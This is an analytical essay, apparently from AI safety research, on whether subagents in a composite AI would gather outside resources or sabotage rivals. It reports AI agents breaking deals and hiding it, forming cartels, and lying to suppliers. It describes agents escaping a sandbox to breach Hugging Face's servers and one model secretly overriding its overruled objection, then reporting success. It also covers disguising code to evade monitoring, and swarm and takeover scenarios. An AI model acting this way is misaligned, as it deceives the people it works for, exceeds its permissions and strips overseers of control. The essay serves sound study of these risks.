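The company Andon Labs tests AI agents in simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models compete in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other. They know their competitors are AI systems but see them only under human pseudonyms.

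In a July 2026 round of a vending test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices.

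The week of silence is a much better example of hidden information than the committees, because Opus 5 stood to gain sales while its rival didn't know the deal was over. Breaking deals may not have been a good strategy, since the model with the highest balance broke far fewer, but one round is too little evidence to tell.

Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, planning to lock a competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

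These plans don't fit neatly into either outward or inward leverage-seeking. The wholesaler gains a new source of income, which improves its own position in a dispute. It can also threaten its customer, who comes to rely on goods that the wholesaler can withhold. A subagent that supplied compute to its rivals could gain both advantages, and it might look helpful until they disagreed.

Both models also lied to suppliers about having better offers elsewhere, which in bargaining terms means they overstated their fallbacks. This lie would be useless under the share formula's assumption that everyone knew the fallbacks. If fallbacks are private, a subagent may find it easier to invent an outside offer than to look for one or to damage a rival. The suppliers weren't members of a composite, but subagents could lie to each other in the same way.

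Models vary considerably in how often they behave like this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models had. In other simulations by the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

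Training seems to explain some of the variation. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced the lies, cartels and threats to business-specific training and to training that made the model resistant to hostile agents, and that the behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. If Andon Labs is right about the cartels, that overstates the change, but a large drop would still mean that greater capability doesn't lead to ruthless bargaining by itself. Anderson also expects that agents rewarded for their apparent contribution to a team would claim credit falsely and obscure their work so that teammates couldn't take credit for it. This forecast closely resembles what the economists' work on influence activities would predict.

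### A community that could explore or attack

Andon Labs told its models to make money and let them choose how. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the agents' values. Their simulated community had 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each day an agent chose one of three factories to work in and received an equal share of that factory's output. It could also send messages, explore, give resources away or attack another agent.

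Resources were scarce. Each agent needed about one unit a day, and at the start the three factories could produce at most 25 between them. An agent that ran out was permanently eliminated.

The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten human values. When they removed benevolence from every agent, the population soon collapsed. It also fell abruptly when they removed benevolence from only about a quarter of the agents. Emphasising power kept the population low.

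Emphasis on power correlated with betrayal and deception (0.87 each), and also with cooperation (0.67). One message from the simulation suggests how these can occur together: "Join forces with me for a guaranteed attack." An agent that recruits allies for an attack is using both strategies that bargaining theory separates.

Zhang and colleagues describe one agent without benevolence that chose a weaker agent, sent it misleading messages to lower its guard, and then attacked. In contest theory, a saboteur usually targets the strongest rival because it wants to outperform the others, but an agent that wants what its victim has may prefer whoever is easiest to rob. Threats in this community also sometimes led to real damage, as can happen when bargaining fails. In one case, an agent demanded resources with a threat and attacked soon after the other refused.

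These results have three main limitations. The agents' values came from a prompt, so the study doesn't show what goals they would have otherwise. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, classified their behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may share the agents' biases. They also designed the community as a stress test, with scarce resources and no institutions. The agents could explore or attack, which is close to the choice between gathering outside resources and sabotaging rivals, but the researchers varied the agents' values and not what they had to give up for each option.

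### Negotiating with a stronger model

A composite could easily contain subagents of unequal ability. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied such differences in more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. The agents divided up items, bargained over treaties or decided together how to spend a budget. More capable agents increased the group's total but also took more from weaker agents. Treaty bargaining was more robust to unequal ability than the other two games. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably improve its results.

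A thesis version of the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), adds that the agents' combined payoff fell as their interests became more opposed. In preliminary tests with more than two agents, the stronger ones sometimes did even better, partly through coalitions.

Negotiating skill gives an agent leverage without outside resources or sabotage. If the earlier formula for unequal splits also applies to AI agents, the most capable member of a mixed team would have the most reason to attack its rivals' fallbacks. The negotiation study doesn't test this, because it varied ability, numbers and competition but not fallbacks.

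*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that more capable models created more value in supply-chain negotiations, but that the division of that value depended heavily on which company had developed each model. A model's results against copies of itself also did not predict its results against other companies' models. Anthropic's experiments on conflict between identical agents may therefore be a poor guide to teams that mix models from several developers.

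Current models may not bargain strategically at all. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but didn't reliably use this to propose good trades. Opening offers and small accommodations had more influence on the outcome. An agent with this weakness could know that a server would improve its position next week and still not think of acquiring it. The theory may therefore overstate how much such models would seek leverage of either kind.

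### Learning agents and scarce apples

Older research comes closer to giving agents a free choice between gathering and attacking. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017) trained pairs of simple agents by trial and error in a game called Gathering. An agent earned one point for each apple it collected, and the apple grew back after a delay. It could also fire a beam at the other agent, and two hits removed the target from the game for a while. Firing the beam earned no points, so an agent could gain from it only by having the apples to itself.

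After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were so plentiful that neither agent could collect them all, the agents had almost no reason to fire.

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents. Those that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, because an attack takes time now and its benefit comes later. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and the larger networks could learn it. In a second game, where two wolves got a larger reward for catching their prey together, larger networks made the agents more cooperative, because hunting together was the harder skill. This suggests that more capable agents can learn harder strategies, including sabotage, without being more hostile in general.

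Later researchers extended this work to larger groups. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a game in which apples grow in patches. If the players strip a patch bare, it does not regrow for the rest of the episode. Players can again disable each other, this time for 50 steps. This leaves fewer harvesters and can reduce overharvesting, much as blocking one job increased the total value of the crowded server.

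The agents in these games learned from scratch and had no language, so they couldn't threaten, promise or agree on shares. The language-model agents of 2026 can do all three. They have also learned about sabotage, truces and cartels in training, so they can start a conflict within minutes of meeting a rival. But scarcity and the benefit of removing a rival affected the behavior of even the agents that began with no ideas about either.

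### How much the experiments say about composite agents

The agents in all these experiments were separate, so the results are a poor guide to latent goals inside one network. They are a better guide to teams of instances, but still a limited one, because the parts of a composite agent have joint work that fighting could harm. The agents in Anthropic's conflict experiment soon discovered each other but had no joint work, and the shopkeepers were competitors from the start.

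Most of the agents also had simpler motives than leverage. They wanted to clear an obstacle, finish a job or sell more goods. Knowing an agent's motive helps predict what it would do under different conditions. An agent that attacks because a rival keeps undoing its work should stop if the two can work separately, but one that attacks to improve its share of an agreement might continue.

The results also depended on the options the agents had. The agents with the backend had little to gain from outside resources, while the agents that owned vending machines had a whole market to exploit. We can therefore learn very little about whether agents prefer sabotage or expansion by comparing how often they sabotaged each other in the first experiment with how often they expanded in the second.

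Anthropic's 120 episodes per model are a good basis for describing what that model does in that situation, but the large number of runs can make broader conclusions seem more certain than they are. Copies of one model behave so similarly that the episodes are more like repeated observations of one person than observations of 120 people.

The models may also suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated, though it didn't always say so. Suspicion might make a model behave better than it otherwise would, or treat the experiment as a game. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a real business the way people can tell a video game from reality.

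Published experiments probably also overrepresent conflict, because results in which agents get along are less interesting. Agents do sometimes cooperate, as those that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did. Anderson notes that developers' published safety assessments contain very few tests of how groups of agents behave. As a result, nobody knows how often conflict occurs in ordinary use.

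### An experiment that would test the choice directly

A direct test would let agents gather outside resources or sabotage each other, and vary how much each option is worth. For example, two agents could do a joint job that earns 100 points to divide between them. If they can't agree on a split, each gets a fallback of 20 points. Before negotiating, each agent can spend points to raise its own fallback by 10, spend points to lower its rival's by 10, or do nothing. Neither change affects the joint job.

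Each purchase costs 2 points. The share formulas then give clear predictions:

| Condition | Value of raising own fallback by 10 | Value of lowering one rival's by 10 | Best choice at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, equal split of the surplus | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Five agents, equal split of the surplus | 8 | 2 | Raise own |
| Two agents, buyer wins 70% of the surplus | 3 | 7 | Lower rival's |
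| Two agents, fallbacks count half as much | 2.5 | 2.5 | Either, for a small gain |
| Two agents, shares fixed in advance | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Two agents, each purchase moves the joint total by 10 in the same direction | 10 | 0 | Raise own |

The first row is the most useful for measuring a preference. The two purchases there are worth the same, so an agent that cares only about points should choose the cheaper one. The researchers could gradually lower the price of sabotage until the agent switched to it. If an agent kept buying outside resources at 2 points when sabotage cost only 1, it would be giving up a point each time to avoid harming its rival.

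The row with fixed shares tests the motive for sabotage, since an agent that still accepts a loss to sabotage its rival there can't be doing it to get a better agreement. A companion condition would keep the shares fixed but let the rival's work interfere with the agent's own. If sabotage appeared only in that condition, the agents would be removing obstacles, as agents seem to have done in Anthropic's experiment.

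In the first stage, a program should calculate the shares so that differences in negotiating skill don't affect the result. The researchers should also ask each agent how a purchase would change its share, because an agent that gets this wrong can't be choosing strategically. In a second stage, the researchers could let the agents negotiate freely to see whether they discover the value of leverage on their own.

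Further versions could vary the following:

- whether the agent or a common budget pays for a purchase
- whether rivals can see who damaged them, and whether they will meet again
- whether the agent must do the damage before talks begin or can buy the ability and hold it in reserve
- whether an outside resource is available during a dispute or only after leaving the group
- whether the agents are copies of one model or come from different developers

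*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) is a precedent for parts of this design. It tested models in negotiation games that included greedy and adversarial players, and its procedures let researchers create new games and make them harder. Those earlier models mostly did badly, so the results may not apply to current ones.

The instructions should use neutral wording. In one of the human tournaments described earlier, people sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the word "sabotage", and a language model may well react to the word too. The researchers should also vary the story between runs, using office space or research budgets as well as compute, so that they don't just measure how a model responds to a single prompt. With 120 independent runs per condition, they could estimate the share of agents choosing sabotage to within about nine percentage points.

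The researchers could make the group more like a composite agent by giving it one set of tools that works only when the members agree. Each member would control a small account and could propose how to use the tools. That would be a reasonable model of a designed council, but it wouldn't test latent goals. Researchers would first need a way to identify two such goals inside a network and to measure how far each is met when they conflict.

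## Whether outward expansion is the greater danger

A direct test could show whether subagents prefer gathering resources or sabotaging each other, but not which is worse for people. Danger here means the expected harm to people, including the composite's operators and users. Harm that subagents do to each other counts only if some of it reaches people.

A rough formula separates the parts:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × harm the composite could do × fraction that people can't stop or undo

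The chance that the composite acts harmfully depends mostly on its aims, and the amount of harm it could do depends on its capacity, meaning its compute, money, access and skill. Predictability has a less direct effect, because people prepare for what they expect and tend to stop a smaller fraction of the harm when they are surprised. Unpredictability also makes the chance of harmful action, the amount of possible harm and the fraction people can stop harder to estimate.

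Suppose a composite has a 2% chance of acting harmfully and could do 1,000 units of harm, of which people could stop or undo half. The expected harm is 10. If outside resources triple the harm it could do, the expected harm rises to 30. But if the operators notice the expansion and tighten their controls enough to stop or undo 90% of the harm, the expected harm falls to 6, less than before the expansion. More resources could also raise the chance of harmful action, since the composite may find harmful plans worth trying that it would once have ignored.

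### The case in four premises

The argument that outward leverage-seeking is the greater danger goes roughly like this:

1. The resources that a subagent gathers are ones that people hold or want.
2. Its gains accumulate.
3. Its rivals have to match those gains to keep their shares.
4. The resources remain after the subagents settle their dispute.

If these premises hold, competition among subagents over shares steadily increases the composite's power and reduces people's, even if no subagent wants power over anyone. Nobody seems to have made the argument in full. Researchers have written a lot about whether AI systems would compete with people for power, but the other three premises are inferences from the bargaining formulas and from how AI systems work.

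### Seeking power and taking it from others

Many researchers who worry about AI expect capable systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to establish how much of this idea is true. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He then works out what an agent that maximises expected utility would probably choose if its goals were randomly generated.

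If one position allows everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If a position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or compute roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept some loss or risk to reach it. A subagent also has another reason to gather resources: they can improve its fallback even if it never uses them.

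Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such an agent will probably choose. A version of his example has ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that cares only about getting one outcome prefers the second, because 25% is better than one chance in nine. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices.

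Tarsney thinks the prediction is most useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would tempt almost any agent. It may be of little use in forecasting what agents will do in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things. If outside gains accumulate, they could therefore increase what a composite can do and also bring it closer to the position where most goals would be served by seeking more power.

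His results apply more naturally to a single subagent than to a composite whose members hold vetoes, since such a composite need not maximise any utility function. He also doesn't claim that real AI systems have random goals. Their values might make them uninterested in power, or make any power they acquire harmless.

The link between gaining power and taking it from others is weaker still. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza together, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can then get a result only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also want to disempower others.

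Subagents bargaining over shares are rivals of each other, but not necessarily of the people around them. A subagent that improves its fallback by studying public weather data takes nothing from anyone. One that rents a server during a shortage leaves another customer waiting, and one that obtains somebody's password reduces that person's control over their account. The first premise is therefore true of only some resources.

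### Whether the gains build up and last

When both subagents in the compute example raised their fallbacks to 40, neither gained a better share, but together they had 40 more units of outside resources. Either would have lost by stopping alone, so the race could easily continue.

If the value of the subagents' joint work doesn't grow, they will eventually have nothing to gain from an agreement. The composite would then probably break up, and people would have to deal with two well-equipped agents that no longer needed each other. The race for outside resources can last longer only if those resources also make the joint work more valuable.

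Rivals may veto a gain, damage it, or demand something in return for accepting it, instead of trying to match it. They also can't respond to a gain they don't know about. A subagent can use a new server to demand better terms only if its rivals believe the server exists, so it has to reveal something that may prompt them to get servers too. If it keeps the server secret in case talks fail, it doesn't set off a race, but it also gets no better offer in the meantime.

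How long the gains last depends on what they are and who controls them. Access to a rented server ends when the payments stop, and an operator can cancel a permission. A stolen password works until somebody changes it. Copied data and useful knowledge are much harder to take back, and a model may keep a habit that training has rewarded long after the original dispute. The best recent evidence on this comes from a case where the agents were mostly on the same side.

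### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular weakness to break into software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access. Some of them found a way to leave messages for each other, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

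Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

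The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the string of characters that counted as proof of success. But they had read about the test online and believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the string in the intended way.

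Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by handing in what they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

Still, the agents' motives were mixed. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

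Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, didn't see malice either. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a narrow aim did not keep the harm small. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

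The group reached outward by cooperating, so none of this is evidence that rivalry drives expansion. When one agent found working Hugging Face credentials, it immediately posted them for all the others to use. A subagent seeking leverage would have had good reason to keep them to itself. Agents with little budget left took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding and found that explicit trades were rare.

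Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and one group ignored requests to pause while its traffic blocked another group's queue. These conflicts hindered the attack, so more competitive agents might well have achieved less. That is a guess, but it suggests that removing rivalry from a composite wouldn't be enough to keep it from expanding and might even help it expand.

Cooperation also seems to have let the agents do more. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. But Anderson points to results from Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software weaknesses as individual agents with the same amount of computation. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where defenders have less time to respond if many agents act at once.

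The incident is most relevant to how long gains last. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, so the work continued when individual agents stopped. Access was easier to take away, and by 13 July Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Some of them noticed that their credentials no longer worked.

The habit of communicating was harder to remove. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board in the first week of July, when it rebuilt the system the agents were using, but agents built another within days. These agents were copies of a model that had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model.

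The group's behaviour would also have been hard to predict from that of individual agents. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most of them joined anyway, and some gave their peers' participation as a reason. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part. Tests of single agents might have revealed the hesitation but not how easily a message from another agent could overcome it.

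The incident is limited evidence about ordinary use because OpenAI had deliberately left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 under the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

### Whether swarms become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of agents acting outside human control, which he calls rogue swarms, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He says his core argument loosely follows Hu and Mallen, who wrote about the risk that agent swarms could indirectly lead to a takeover. He describes three processes.

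- **Formation:** An ambitious goal needs more compute, intelligence and permissions than a modest one. An agent with such a goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it is more likely to recruit others.
- **Drift:** Agents in a swarm may occasionally pick up new goals. The more ambitious ones give an agent more reason to seek influence, so those goals spread further.
- **Selection:** Monitoring and accidents destroy some swarms. The ones that survive tend to be more persistent and better hidden, and Anderson expects them to be more ambitious as well.

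If this is right, a subagent that recruits allies to improve its bargaining position could start something that grows well beyond the original dispute and affects the composite's aims as well as its capacity. But Anderson does not apply the argument to bargaining between subagents, and the incident he uses to illustrate it only partly supports it.

The Hugging Face agents mainly looked for others after getting stuck, as formation would predict. But they probably got stuck because their tasks were impossible. An agent can need help with a very modest goal if that goal is out of reach. Anderson replies that as agents become more capable, those that still get stuck will increasingly be the ones with ambitious goals. That seems plausible as long as developers stop giving agents broken tasks.

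OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the collective. This was a real change in what they were trying to do, and instrumental convergence would predict it, since these things are useful for many purposes. But the swarm's underlying goal hardly changed. Anderson describes that goal as getting the answers to the evaluation, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on understanding the scorer. On either account the goal stayed narrow, which Anderson concedes is evidence against drift.

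The rebuilt message board is consistent with selection, because a group that can re-form after losing its means of communication is more likely to last. It is less clear that a persistent group will also be ambitious, since a swarm could be extremely persistent about passing a test and have no other goal. This was also a single incident in which most of the central agents stopped running within a few days, so it is a poor test of processes that might take many rounds of growth and loss.

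Anderson's warning about correlated failures has better support. Copies of a model that meet the same situation may all start to misbehave at once, even if none of them had a harmful goal beforehand. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Such a sudden change may be worse for people outside than a slow drift, because it leaves them less time to respond.

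### Gains that hurt nobody

One reply to the case against expansion is that some outward gains, like the server that also helped the joint work, leave the rival no worse off, so it has no need to match them. This answers the claim that every gain must start a race, but it doesn't make such gains safer for people outside the AI. It may also make expansion more likely, because no subagent then has a reason to veto it. A council that trades votes may even approve expansions that leave the council worse off overall.

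Another reply is that people can often see expansion happening. A subagent that wants a server has to open an account, pay for the server and send traffic to it, whereas it can mislead a rival without leaving the machine. The Hugging Face agents worked hard to get past automated checks but made little effort to hide from people, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about avoiding human detection.

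OpenAI still failed to stop them. One of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. They advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, but its incident managers didn't realise what the messages meant. OpenAI found the cause only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

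So visibility helps only if somebody understands what they see and has the authority to stop it. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If those measures work, they would make this kind of expansion much less dangerous, but agents would be just as inclined to attempt it.

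The best reply is that much expansion is lawful and harms nobody, as when an instance rents a server at the market price with its operator's permission. People who say that a composite is dangerous because it has acquired resources must then explain what it is likely to do with them. A composite with good aims may use them for something useful, as Tarsney's remark about harmless power allows.

Lawful buying can still increase the danger if the composite's aims are uncertain, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how it holds the resources. The composite from the start of this section had a 2% chance of acting harmfully and an expected harm of 10. If it rented a server that let it do another 500 units of harm, but the operators could prevent nine tenths of that by switching the server off, the expected harm would rise only to 11. If it instead gained the same capacity from copied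 passwords, and people could prevent just a tenth of the extra harm, the expected harm would rise to 19.

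## Whether internal sabotage is the greater danger

The composite with an expected harm of 10 might be safer if its subagents spent their time attacking each other. If sabotage halves the 1,000 units of harm the composite could do and changes nothing else, the expected harm falls to 5.

*Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) draws on research on human self-control to argue that an AI with several independent goals competing for completion may be more stable and ultimately safer than an AI with some other goal structure. But goals can compete without damaging each other, so this doesn't show that sabotage is good for people. Sabotage would be good for people only if it wasted capability that could have done harm, exposed the composite's conflicts, or let the subagents check one another.

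### What each benefit requires

Waste protects people only if harmful actions need whatever the subagents waste. Suppose a composite has 100 units of compute and loses 90 of them to infighting. Its users will find it almost useless, but leaking their private data might take only 5 units. Operators who notice the slow service may also add more compute without asking where the 90 units went.

Sabotage is exposed only if someone sees the damage and understands its cause. In Anthropic's experiment, many of the agents that fought over a backend eventually explained the conflict in writing and asked for a person to step in, which would make the conflict plain to an overseer. But a crash caused by sabotage can look just like one caused by a bug. When OpenAI's agents brought down an internal service, the company missed the real cause.

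Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a more developed defence of the idea that AIs could check one another. He suggests that cooperating AIs could band together against any AI that tried to take too much power. He calls such a group an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes, and thinks it plausible that several AIs with different goals would be less risky than a single powerful one. His two conditions are that no AI is stronger than the rest combined and that the AIs do not collude against people.

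Sabotage can break the first condition. Suppose four subagents have strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10. The three weaker ones can restrain the strongest because their combined strength is 60. If the strongest disables the second strongest, the remaining two have a combined strength of only 30, and nothing inside the composite can restrain it.

The subagents also need to judge plans differently. If either of two subagents can block a harmful plan, and each independently does so half the time, a quarter of such plans get through, compared with half if the two are copies that always reach the same judgement.

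### Hendrycks on intrasystem conflict

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent with parts may have adversaries inside itself as well as outside. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes an extreme case in which parts of a system pursue their own goals at the expense of the overall goal. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* calls this intrasystem goal conflict, a clash between the interests of a system's parts that distorts how the whole system works.

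In Hendrycks's explanation, an AI agent that receives a goal from its operators may divide it among sub-agents, which may then take over and substitute their own goals, much as coup plotters do in a government. The system then loses what he calls unity of purpose, or alignment at every level of its organisation. In the 2023 paper, he adds that sub-agents may have reasons to manipulate or overpower the agents they depend on, simply to preserve themselves.

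Dividing a goal among subagents can also go wrong without any of them rebelling, because the parts may not add up to the original goal. In 2010, as part of their normal work, the US Department of Agriculture was encouraging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was encouraging them to eat less saturated fat.

Most of the support for this account comes from analogies with genes, gut bacteria, governments and companies. These analogies make it plausible that an AI system could have such conflicts, but they don't help much in estimating how frequent or serious the conflicts would be.

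A bigger problem with using the account to show that sabotage is dangerous is that Hendrycks is mainly worried about systems whose operators gave them a good goal. Conflict that distorts a good goal is bad for people, but the same conflict in a system with a harmful goal may protect them. Hendrycks himself says that a system without unity of purpose is worse at carrying out its goals, and the optimistic case relies on this. Whether the conflict helps or hurts people therefore depends heavily on which subagent loses.

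### When the restraining subagent loses

Hendrycks describes an "artificial conscience", a separate module that reviews the actions an agent is considering and removes the unacceptable ones. He thinks it could prevent many harmful actions if it were robust enough that the agent could not destroy it. The module is an obvious target for sabotage because it blocks actions that would further the agent's goals.

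Suppose sabotage disables a restraining subagent of this kind. The harm the composite can do falls from 1,000 units to 500, but the chance that it acts harmfully rises from 2% to 10%. If people can stop half the harm in either case, the expected harm rises from 10 units to 25. Because the composite can do half as much harm as before, people are worse off only if the chance of harmful action more than doubles, to above 4%.

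A restraining subagent won't always be the victim. If the others disable a reckless subagent instead, the system may become both less able and less likely to act harmfully. Contest theory predicts that saboteurs usually attack the strongest rival, or sometimes the one that is easiest to damage. A subagent that can veto every plan is a strong rival, and it may also be easy to damage if it only reviews plans and has no tools of its own. This suggests that restraining subagents would be attacked more often than if targets were chosen at random, but nobody has tested it.

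### Sabotage that misleads overseers

A subagent that hides something from its rivals will often hide it from people too, because both rivals and people rely on the same records. In Anthropic's backend experiment, an instance of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript in routine health checks, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. An engineer who ran the same check would have got the same false answer.

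Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested whether models would mislead their supervisors directly. In one simulation, a model working as a research agent at an AI company had objected to a training experiment on another model, and the project lead had overruled it. In the run that the report describes most fully, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly arranged for the training to go ahead without the disputed change and then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions. Otherwise, the team would have released a model wrongly believing it had the approved change.

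Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models hid none in 200 runs. Together, the twelve models made about 100 unauthorised interventions in 240 runs and told the team about nearly nine tenths of them.

Most of the interventions therefore exposed a disagreement, as the optimistic case predicts. But in each case a single model worked against its supervisors for reasons it considered ethical. A subagent that attacks a rival for leverage has more reason to hide it, because the rival may retaliate. The simulation had no rival subagents, so it can't show how often they would sabotage each other. It does show that a concealed intervention can leave records that look normal, whereas the team would at least have learned from an open refusal where the disagreement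 lay.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates because they were deliberately searching for failures and had developed the scenario by testing it on only some of the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether considering this possibility affected its behavior.

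Misleading the overseers does the most damage where oversight was working well. Suppose a composite has a 2% chance of harmful action and a capacity of 1,000, and people can normally stop 90% of the harm. The expected harm is then 2. If sabotage halves the capacity but false records leave people able to stop only 50% of the harm, the expected harm rises to 5. If people could stop only half the harm to begin with, the expected harm would start at 10, and halving the capacity would keep it from rising above 10 even if oversight failed completely.

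### Damage to things people own

The bargaining formulas include only the subagents' gains and losses, so they omit any harm that sabotage can do to outsiders. In the archive example, the experimenter gained 10 by deleting files that its rival needed more than it did. If the archive also held records worth 200 to customers, neither subagent's calculation would include that loss.

The agents in Anthropic's experiment were fighting over software that was supposed to belong to somebody else. Such a fight could harm people even without a hostile plan, because an unusable backend harms anyone who depends on it.

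Subagents that sabotage each other can destroy only what they can reach, so the damage has a limit. That limit may be low for a team that maintains one company's website, and backups would lower it further. It would be much higher for a composite that managed a hospital's records or a power grid. Gathering outside resources also raises the limit, because it gives the subagents more of other people's property to fight over.

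### Whether ruthless subagents win

A fight could leave the composite under the control of whichever subagent was most willing to do damage. Hendrycks argues more generally that natural selection favours selfish traits, where "selfish" means spreading one's own information at the expense of others, with or without intending harm. He gives the example of foxes that share all their food. If one fox steals from the common store during a famine, her offspring may survive while others starve, and the next generation will contain more thieves.

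Suppose one subagent in five is ruthless, and each ruthless subagent leaves twice as many copies as each of the others in every round. The ruthless share then grows from 20% to 80% after four rounds. But if the operators remove half of the ruthless subagents in each round, the share stays at 20%, and if they remove more than half, it falls.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object to Hendrycks that AI developers can choose obedient, unaggressive systems, just as farmers have bred animals for docility. They argue that even fierce competition between AI systems needn't favour selfish ones if the people choosing between them want something else. Boudry and Friederich agree, though, that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

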